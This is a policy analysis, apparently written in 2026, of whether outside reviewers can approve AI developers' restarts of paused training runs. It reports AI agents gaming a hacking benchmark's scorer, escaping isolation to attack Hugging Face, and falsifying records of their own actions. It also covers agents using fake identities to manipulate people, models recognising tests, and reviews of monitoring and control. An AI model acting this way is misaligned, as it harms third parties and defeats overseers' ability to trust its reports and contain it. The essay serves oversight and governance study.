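An AI developer could earn authority over its restarts in a similar way. For a trial period, the developer and an outside reviewer would each judge every restart separately, and the developer could decide alone once it had a good record of agreement. The small number of restarts is again a problem. By this summer, the FAA was letting Boeing build up to 47 MAX jets a month, so eight months of alternating checks could cover hundreds of planes. If two judges agree on 300 cases in a row, one can be 95% confident that they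 disagree less than about 1% of the time, but after only six agreements in a row, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 39%.

### Who paid, who could refuse and how mistakes came to light

The table compares these cases with the AI restarts of 2026.

| Case | Who judged | Who paid the judge | Who could refuse | How a wrong call came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | An auditor whom the plant chose | The plant | The state pollution board could punish or close a plant | Rarely, because almost nobody rechecked the readings |
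| Gujarat, new system | An auditor assigned at random | A common pool | The same board | Engineers remeasured a fifth of the readings, usually within weeks |
| H5N1 research, 2013 | The researchers | Their employers and funders | National authorities; for American-funded work, the US government | Probably only through an accident |
| Uber, 2018 | Uber, with advice from a law firm | Uber | State officials, with uncertain legal force in Pennsylvania | A federal investigation, published after the restart |
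| Cruise, 2024 | Cruise, with two outside reviews | Cruise | California, for driverless cars in that state | Regulators and prosecutors |
| Boeing's final checks since 2025 | Boeing's inspectors, at first in alternating weeks with the FAA's | Boeing for its own, the government for the FAA's | The FAA | Comparison with the FAA's findings, or a failure in service |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside, as far as is known | New incidents, some of which took months to surface |

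The accidents cannot show how often self-interest distorts a decision, since Uber, Cruise and Boeing were scrutinized this closely because they failed. Companies often restart production lines and reopen factories, and hardly anyone writes about the decisions that turn out well. The experiments avoid this problem, but their results vary widely. Accountants with imaginary clients showed a modest bias, while auditors in Gujarat passed most of the violations they should have caught.

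AI developers probably fall somewhere between Gujarat's auditors and the accountants. Their staff have much better reasons to want the truth than the auditors did, since another break-in would embarrass the company and a disaster might ruin it. But they have far more at stake than the accountants, their standards are vaguer than an emissions limit, and nobody outside the company can refuse to let them resume. Even an unbiased developer might accept more risk than the public would, because others would bear most of the harm.

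The slow feedback may be the easiest of these problems to fix. Gujarat's auditors knew that someone might soon remeasure the same chimney, whereas a manager who clears a restart may not learn for months, or ever, whether it was a mistake. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A developer could have a separate team plant 20 known flaws in a training environment before the review that precedes a restart. If the reviewers found only 12, they would have good reason to think they had also missed real flaws, and they would know this before the run began.

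## Can outside reviewers judge whether a developer is ready?

An approver can improve on a developer's decision only if it can tell a sound restart from a premature one. That takes skill, time, access to the developer's systems and enough independence to give an unwelcome answer. The best evidence on whether outsiders can do this comes from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. In 2026 their staff reviewed work at OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes from inside the companies' offices, and found weaknesses that insiders had apparently missed. Neither company is known to have asked them whether it was ready to restart.

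### Reviewers at OpenAI before the August restart

Outside researchers were at OpenAI for much of the time between the July break-in and the restart of its largest training run on August 28. From July 21 to August 11, a METR employee and a Redwood employee looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, as well as the monitors' instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). They estimated how much of the agents' work the system covered and examined whether an agent could disable or subvert it. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

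Another METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year and also found several new vulnerabilities, as METR reported in March. In these exercises, one or two people learned enough in three weeks to find flaws that the company's engineers seem to have overlooked. This is evidence against the argument, made by defenders of self-certification, that outsiders can't learn a company's systems quickly enough to judge them.

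Rein and Kaufman, the outsiders who knew OpenAI's monitoring best, examined it as it stood on July 21 and did not evaluate the changes that were under way. OpenAI relied on new safeguards they had not assessed when it decided to restart the large run.

A separate team, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigated the break-in itself, spending six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to trick the automated scorer of a hacking benchmark, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

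The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained falsifications, all of them small. This is a warning for anyone reviewing a restart, because transcripts are among a reviewer's main evidence. A careful reviewer would compare them with records that the model can't reach, such as network logs on a separate system.

The investigators also had far more evidence than three people could read. Semafor reported that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 working years. The team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. When the team raised questions in its early reports to OpenAI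 about how the data had been put together and what was missing, OpenAI invited it back and shared more.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the company's own inquiry and its planned repairs. Fortune (2026) reported that the team published its 91-page report on August 26, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page account. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking it was outside their scope. Two days before the restart, the public could therefore read an outside analysis of how the agents had behaved but had no outside opinion on whether that behavior could recur.

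METR had proposed in July that investigators of such incidents get much more access. According to The Decoder, it said they should be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested experiments that leave out parts of the training data to see how the behavior changes. Those experiments might take longer than some of this year's pauses.

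### Reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments

METR mostly examined Anthropic's reasoning about risk. In October it published an assessment of the company's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the company's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

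The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

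METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic would do little to reassure someone deciding whether to resume training. More training usually makes a model more capable, so if the risk is low only because the model can't do much, it may not stay low until the end of the run. An approver who heard only that METR agreed would not know about this problem.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated research. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review that took them into account. Although METR had no power to block anything, it could evidently get Anthropic to improve its argument.

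METR's longest project at Anthropic this year measured how much the company's progress had sped up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or the unreleased models.

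On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

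Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is double the normal rate, so METR's estimates fall on both sides of it. After eleven weeks, a skilled team could tell that Anthropic was probably near the threshold, but not whether Anthropic had crossed it. Reviewers could be just as unsure whether a developer had met an exit condition, even one with a precise number.

METR did give the public a more accurate picture, though. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that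 the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but treats it as plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, though METR's review may not have influenced this.

The table compares METR's and Redwood's main reviews from the second half of the year.

| Review | Time spent | What reviewers could use | What they could not judge | Published |
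|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring (Rein and Kaufman) | Three weeks | Code, monitor settings, documents and staff | Changes under way after July 21 | October 22 |
| The Hugging Face break-in (Wijk and colleagues) | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI's repairs and its own inquiry | August 26 |
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Not public | The internal Risk Report | Anything not in that report | October 20 |
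| Research acceleration at Anthropic (METR) | Eleven weeks | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Which side of the threshold Anthropic was on | November 5 |

### What reviewers may publish

Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from the acceleration assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

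The terms have varied between reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole October review of misalignment risk, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report used more than a hundred.

If an approver decides on a restart using evidence that the public never sees, the public has to trust the approver much as it now has to trust the company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that investigators should publish enough for other scientists to form their own views. Otherwise, she writes, it is very hard to tell whether an evaluator did a good job, and companies can get away with hiring friendly ones. Publication also lets rival developers copy methods that work, and it brings in outside scientists, who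 could suffer from a loss of control over AI but stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster.

Cotra, who helped investigate the break-in, accepts that companies will need to keep some secrets. For most restarts, a reviewer could probably publish how many tests the company ran, how many it failed and what it changed, without helping a competitor build a better model. The reviewer would have to withhold details of any open flaw until it was fixed, since attackers could use them.

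Companies also have to consider whether reviewers can protect what they learn. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believed the attackers got no sensitive information.

### How long a review takes

Published outside reviews have often taken longer than the 30 days Anthropic's policy gives reviewers, and longer than OpenAI's September halt, which lasted at most eleven days. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August report at least seven and nine weeks after the report, and its first review of the February report took more than two months to appear.

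These dates probably overstate how long a decision would take. Rein and Kaufman's exercise ended on August 11 and their public account came out ten weeks later, but OpenAI presumably had the findings much sooner. An approver could give the company a decision first and negotiate redactions afterward.

Eleven days would still be tight for reviewers starting from nothing. If they had arrived on September 25, when OpenAI announced its halt, they would have had six days before the restart, as long as Wijk and colleagues spent on site. They might have checked one or two narrow points, such as whether the automatic shutdown that had just failed was now working. They could hardly have searched OpenAI's training environment for every way out that the company's own agents had missed.

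### Evaluators inside the company

Outside reviewers who already work at the developer's offices have an advantage. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

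Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. In November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation.

Suppose a reviewer needs two weeks to learn a company's systems and one week to test a repair. A reviewer who arrives when the pause begins would need three weeks. An evaluator already embedded at the company would know its systems, so they would need only the week of testing and could finish within an eleven-day pause. They may also have seen the company's earlier failed checks.

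Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as their access, EconoTimes reported. Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers for months may also come to share their hopes for the next model. In the experiment with buyers' and sellers' advisers, being on one side was enough to bias people's estimates. Anthropic and METR could rotate the evaluators, but each new one would have to spend time learning the systems.

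The developer and its reviewers could also save time by agreeing on exit conditions before anything goes wrong. If those at Northfield had agreed in advance on how to decide whether a test was faulty, resolving the nine disputed tests might have taken an afternoon. Anthropic has until January to reach such an agreement about its delayed pretraining. But nobody can write every condition in advance. Before July, few people would have thought to ask OpenAI for proof that 1,200 isolated agents could not find one another.

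If the developer restarts low-risk work while the review continues, reviewers can watch the new safeguards in operation and see whether the monitors catch real problems as well as staged ones. This helps less if the danger appears only in the largest runs. One limitation Anthropic lists for its August risk assessment is that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

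### Who could do the work, and who pays

The acceleration assessment took roughly 28 person-weeks and covered one question at one company. Putting six evaluators in each of the twelve companies with scaling policies would take 72 people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies that build them. METR and Redwood probably could not supply that many, and few other organizations have done comparable work inside a leading developer.

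A review group can cover more companies if it examines each less closely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and covers a single month. An approver could use a broad assessment like this to see where a company's controls were weak before a pause, but not whether a particular repair had worked.

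Money seems to be less scarce than people. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, 72 of them would cost $36 million a year, and the commitments would pay for almost two years. But METR also has a lot of other research to fund.

METR took no payment from the companies for the break-in investigation or the acceleration assessment. This avoids the worst feature of Gujarat's old system, in which factories paid their own auditors. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. The companies also decide which reviewers to let in, and need not invite the same people back.

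Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced some of their choices in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, although they stood by their conclusions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic, and objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

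METR's verdicts on Anthropic's reports suggest that it can deliver bad news to a company whose next invitation it needs. But a critical review only embarrasses a company somewhat, whereas a refusal to let a large training run restart could cost it millions of dollars a day. No reviewer has yet had to refuse a restart to such a company. The reviews also depended on the companies being basically honest. In 2025, after reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

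### Government testers

Government institutes don't need donations or fees from the companies they test. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models, and METR works with it. METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American institute.

Neither the British nor the American institute is known to certify that a model is safe or that a developer is ready to resume. When the British government founded its institute in 2023, it wrote that testing was not meant to declare any system safe. Testers report what a model did under certain conditions. Certifying would also require them to decide whether those results are good enough and to take the blame if they were wrong. The institutes could still lend their tests and staff to whoever makes the decision.

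Official testers can also have accidents. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that during one of the British institute's security evaluations, AI agents created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. An institute testing a model that had just escaped from its developer would need an environment it could not escape.

### What tests can confirm

A reviewer could be much surer about some parts of a restart than others. The table gives rough judgments for five claims that a developer might make.

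| Developer's claim | How a reviewer could check it | How sure the reviewer could be |
|---|---|---|
| A known flaw is gone | Inspect the repair and try the same attack again | Very sure |
| The automatic shutdown works | Trigger it without warning during realistic runs | Fairly sure, for the kinds of failure tested |
| The monitors cover every run | Compare their records with logs of computing use | Fairly sure, if the logs are complete |
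| No other way out remains | Have skilled people and AI agents search for one | Not very sure, because a better search might find one |
| The model is aligned | Study its behavior, its reasoning and its training | Not sure, because no settled method exists |

Tests can confirm some things, such as whether the shutdown works. If it failed 5% of the time, the chance of 59 successful drills in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A reviewer who saw 59 successes could therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%, provided the drills resembled real emergencies. A company might be able to run that many drills in a day or two.

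Drills can't establish alignment in the same way, because a misaligned model might behave well whenever it recognizes a test. Cotra writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or just taught it to game the benchmark. She also finds companies' claims about these risks too imprecise to verify, so she would rather have third parties gather new evidence than check those claims. Anthropic concedes in its Risk Report that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and may have stronger hidden abilities.

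Passing an alignment test is weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can recognize the test. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1%. If it recognizes most tests and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. A reviewer would need to know which pass rate is closer to the truth, and at present nobody does.

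An approver who insisted on proof of alignment would never let any work restart. A more practical test is whether the developer's containment and monitoring would hold even if the model were misaligned. Reviewers can investigate that by attacking the safeguards, as the METR and Redwood employees did at OpenAI in July. But their assurances will become less reliable as models improve, because a more capable model may find a way out that the reviewers could not.

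## Can outside approval bind a developer without a law?

If outside reviewers can only advise, a developer can restart against their advice, however capable they are. It could give them more power without a law by signing a contract or changing its corporate charter. But most private arrangements leave the developer a way out, such as paying damages or rewriting the rule, and the people who could enforce them often want the work to restart too. No AI developer has announced a binding outside veto over its restarts.

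### From public pressure to legal duty

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The versions differ in who decides when work resumes and what happens to a developer that disobeys.

| Version | Who decides when to resume | Who enforces the decision | How a developer could escape it |
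|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer | Nobody, apart from critics and whistleblowers | Ignore the criticism |
| Pausing agreement | The developers together | The other developers, through contractual penalties | Pay the penalty |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor, under its contract with each developer | Break the contract and pay damages |
| Required pausing | A regulator, on the auditor's recommendation | The regulator, which can impose fines | Lobby for weak rules or lax enforcement |

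The restarts of 2026 all followed the voluntary version. Under it, Alaga and Schuett would have developers publish their test results so that other researchers can raise concerns. They expect public pressure to affect how long a pause lasts, but warn that money, prestige or national interests may outweigh it, and that it may fade once journalists move on. They would prefer any of the other three versions.

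### A published promise

A developer could announce that it will not resume until a named reviewer agrees, but members of the public usually can't sue if it breaks that promise. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act if the promise misled customers. Investors in a listed company such as Anthropic might sue if a false statement cost them money.

But these remedies are for deception, and a company that openly withdraws its promise and restarts a few days later has not necessarily misled anyone. In February 2026, Anthropic openly withdrew its original promise to pause.

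Anthropic's newer measures are even easier to withdraw because, according to Parekh, Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. One is the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found this wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which suggests that even a company that wants strict rules will accept only mild ones until its competitors have to follow strict ones too.

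### A contract with the reviewer

Northfield, the invented company with the disputed escape tests, could sign a contract not to restart without its reviewer's written consent. If it restarted anyway, the reviewer could sue. But Alaga and Schuett point out that in many countries it is difficult or impossible to force a company to do what it agreed to, so Northfield might choose to pay damages instead.

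The damages for breaching the contract could be tiny. Courts normally award enough to cover the loss the breach caused, and a reviewer loses almost nothing when Northfield restarts a training run. The people with the most to lose are those whose systems the model might break into, but they have not signed the contract and could not sue under it unless it gave them that right.

Alaga and Schuett suggest penalties large enough to make a breach prohibitively expensive, perhaps tied to the developer's revenue. Suppose restarting is worth $20 million a day to Northfield and the reviewer wants 30 more days of repairs. An early restart is then worth $600 million, so a $100 million penalty would not deter it. If Northfield thought it had only a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion. American courts might refuse to enforce a penalty that large, because they generally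 reject contract terms that punish a breach instead of compensating for it.

The reviewer might do better to ask for a court order that stops the run. The contract could support that request by stating that money would not repair the harm from an unapproved restart, although a judge would not have to agree. The reviewer would also need to learn of the restart in time to act. OpenAI disclosed its October restart 22 days after it happened, so a contract would have to require immediate notice or give the reviewer direct access to records of computing use.

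Even if a contract is well written, the parties can agree to change or end it. Northfield could ask the reviewer to loosen the terms during a pause, and a reviewer hoping for more work might agree. To prevent this, the contract could require a third party's consent to any change.

Reviewers may also be afraid to take on this role, because victims may sue them if they approve a restart that ends in disaster, and the developer may accuse them of negligence if they refuse. METR's recent commitments of about $71 million would cover less than a day and a half of Anthropic's spending on research computing, so a single claim for the cost of a delay could ruin METR. The developer could promise not to sue and to pay the reviewer's legal costs, but the reviewer would then depend on the developer for protection. Insurance paid for by several developers would leave the reviewer more independent.

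A reviewer's approval should not excuse the developer from liability. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. If the same principle applied to a reviewer's approval, the developer would still have a reason to look for dangers the reviewer had missed.

### One auditor for several developers

Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor especially promising, because it would do much of what they want from a law and developers might actually agree to it. It would work like this:

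1. Each participating developer signs a contract with the same outside auditor and lets it test all of the developer's frontier models. The auditor writes and updates the tests, with advice from the developers.
2. If a model fails, the auditor tells its developer, which must stop training that model and developing or deploying similar ones.
3. The auditor notifies the other developers, which must also stop work on similar models.
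4. The auditor investigates why the model failed, with the developers' cooperation, while the developer contains the model and tries to make it safer.
5. Nobody resumes the paused work until the auditor gives permission.

The scheme partly addresses the concern that a careful company will fall behind while it waits. If three companies have signed and one company's model fails a hacking test, the other two must also stop similar work, so they cannot use the pause to overtake the first. They might persuade the auditor to let them resume sooner if their own models lack the dangerous ability. A company that has not signed could keep going.

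Using one auditor would make the tests consistent. Alaga and Schuett expect outside testers to be less biased than a developer's own staff. If each developer chose a different auditor, the auditors might together catch more kinds of failure, but they would find it harder to agree on what counted as a failure. A company that was behind might even want its auditor to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

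Developers would be giving a lot of power to one auditor, whose decisions could cost them billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett think developers might agree if they trusted the auditor, the tests were objective and their main competitors joined, but even that might not be enough. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought only ARC Evals, since renamed METR, could be that auditor.

The events of 2026 showed two weaknesses in the design. First, a failed test triggers the pause, but OpenAI paused after break-ins and escapes, so the contracts would also have to cover incidents. Second, testing itself can be dangerous. Alaga and Schuett compared some evaluations to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and warned that an irresponsible tester could increase the risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability.

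The auditor would also have to confirm that the developer restarted the model the auditor had cleared. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested differed from the one OpenAI released. A cloud provider could compare a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with the auditor's copy. For a training run, though, this check would cover only the starting point, because the weights change as soon as training resumes.

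Developers might spend the pause improving their algorithms on smaller models, then apply all the improvements at once when they restart the large run. The model could gain abilities much faster than it did before the pause. An auditor would have to judge the new run, which might be quite different from the one the developer stopped.

### Charter clauses and trustees' consent

A company's charter is harder to change than a policy or a contract. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and amending a Delaware charter generally requires a board proposal and a stockholder vote. A charter clause could forbid the company to restart paused frontier training without an outside body's consent. If management ignored the clause, stockholders could ask a Delaware court to stop the training, and the clause could also let the outside body sue.

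Anthropic could instead give the right of consent to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. That would be a smaller change, since the trustees already vote on some Risk Reports. But they are part of Anthropic's own governance, so an outsider would have a veto only if the trustees had to follow the outsider's verdict.

Anthropic's founders control just over half the vote on most stockholder matters, so with the board's support they could probably adopt such a clause and later repeal it. To prevent this, the clause would have to require the outside body's consent to any repeal.

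Delaware law allows a charter to limit the board's powers, so a developer could use a charter clause to require a reviewer's approval before restarting. Without one, directors who believed that a restart would benefit the company might feel obliged to fight a reviewer's refusal. People sometimes object that directors cannot hand over this decision because they owe duties to stockholders, but that is a better argument for using a charter clause than for leaving the decision to management. Directors' duties at Anthropic and OpenAI are also broader than making money for stockholders.

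OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware suggest that a developer could also promise a public official not to restart without outside approval. The official would have lawyers and could act without another invitation from the company. But OpenAI made its agreements when it wanted the attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring, and a developer that needs nothing from such officials would have less reason to sign.

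### Insurers, lenders, customers and cloud providers

Companies that do business with a developer could make outside approval a condition of their contracts. An insurer, for example, could refuse to cover losses from a training run that restarted without it. The developer could then go uninsured, and might not lose much. The threat of losing coverage would be weakest for the worst disasters, which insurers might be unable to cover anyway.

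A lender could treat an unapproved restart as a default and demand repayment. But lenders can waive their conditions, and they may want the developer to resume earning.

Large customers could reserve the right to cancel. Many of Anthropic's business customers can already leave at short notice, so they have some influence. But they buy finished models and might not hear about a restart in training until months later, when the new model was on sale and they wanted to use it.

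Cloud providers have the most direct control because a developer that rents its computers cannot train without them. Alaga and Schuett suggest that providers could change their terms of service to restrict computing access during a pause, and also imagine hardware that runs only models an auditor has approved. A similar lock on a paused run would work before harm occurred, whereas an insurer or lender could act only afterward.

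A company that controls a developer's access to computing may have a stake in when the developer resumes. Google, for example, sells computing to Anthropic, has invested in it and competes with it, so it could have selfish reasons either to restore Anthropic's access early or to withhold it. A developer with its own data centers, such as Google, could avoid this control altogether.

Investors might also punish a developer for accepting an outside veto. Alaga and Schuett think the leading developers could overcome this by acting together, since investors would then have few better places to put their money. But acting together creates a legal problem.

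### Antitrust law and the subscribers' lawsuit

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett identify the main rules as Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Both restrict agreements that harm competition, and American courts might not accept public safety as a defense.

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

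The plaintiffs date most of the coordination to September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A signed contract to pause would give plaintiffs much stronger evidence than these public statements.

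Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. By that reasoning, one developer could safely let a reviewer veto its restarts. The legal risk grows when several developers promise to stop together.

Alaga and Schuett expect separate contracts with a third party to avoid the antitrust problem, though they stress that they are not antitrust experts. Separate contracts are not always enough. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organized price fixing among five book publishers, even though each had its own contract with Apple. A mutual auditor would have a far better purpose than raising prices, but developers would still take a legal risk if each joined only on condition that its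 rivals did too.

Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay. Huamani reported that he wanted the US government to mediate safety talks among developers "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, found that most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might reassure developers about sharing an auditor, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

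### The shared limits OpenAI proposed

Ten weeks after the lawsuit, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed another kind of joint restraint in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would agree on the limits and would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. A developer that had stopped at a limit would therefore have the same condition for resuming as its competitors.

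Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. OpenAI tests its models on internal code excluded from their training and reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, where a perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely fragments.

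Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior reached a concrete milestone. But each developer would measure perplexity on its own private code, and neither Pachocki's essay nor Altman and Brockman's names an outside verifier. Without one, each developer would still certify itself.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that results from different companies' code are not comparable. He also warned that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, both have a loss of about 0.904, but because of later training, GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5.

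A pretraining limit has a serious flaw as a rule for restarts, because it is measured before reinforcement learning takes place. OpenAI's pauses mainly stopped reinforcement learning, so restarting it would not have crossed the limit. The limit would be more relevant to the pretraining that Anthropic has postponed until January. Kaplan's reply raised the possibility of outside checks by evaluators embedded in the companies, but evaluators cannot prevent a breach if they can only report it.

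### What existing law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 can make a developer's voluntary commitment legally enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow its published safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. If the developer's framework gave an outside reviewer a veto over restarting, California could penalize the developer for restarting without the reviewer's consent.

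But the bill does not require such a veto, and developers can remove one they have included. A developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and explain the change, so it might restart before the public learns that the veto is gone. The penalty is also small. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of more than $1 million every half hour on computing for research and development.

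Two other states have passed similar laws, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). They are presumably New York and Illinois, whose laws Amodei mentioned in June alongside California's. None of these laws is known to require outside approval for a restart.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A developer might hesitate to restart against the Commission's wishes if it risked such a fine and the loss of its European customers.

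But these powers mainly cover models on the market. It is less clear that the Commission could keep a US training run stopped before the developer offered the resulting model in Europe. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins as soon as this month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the testing involved.

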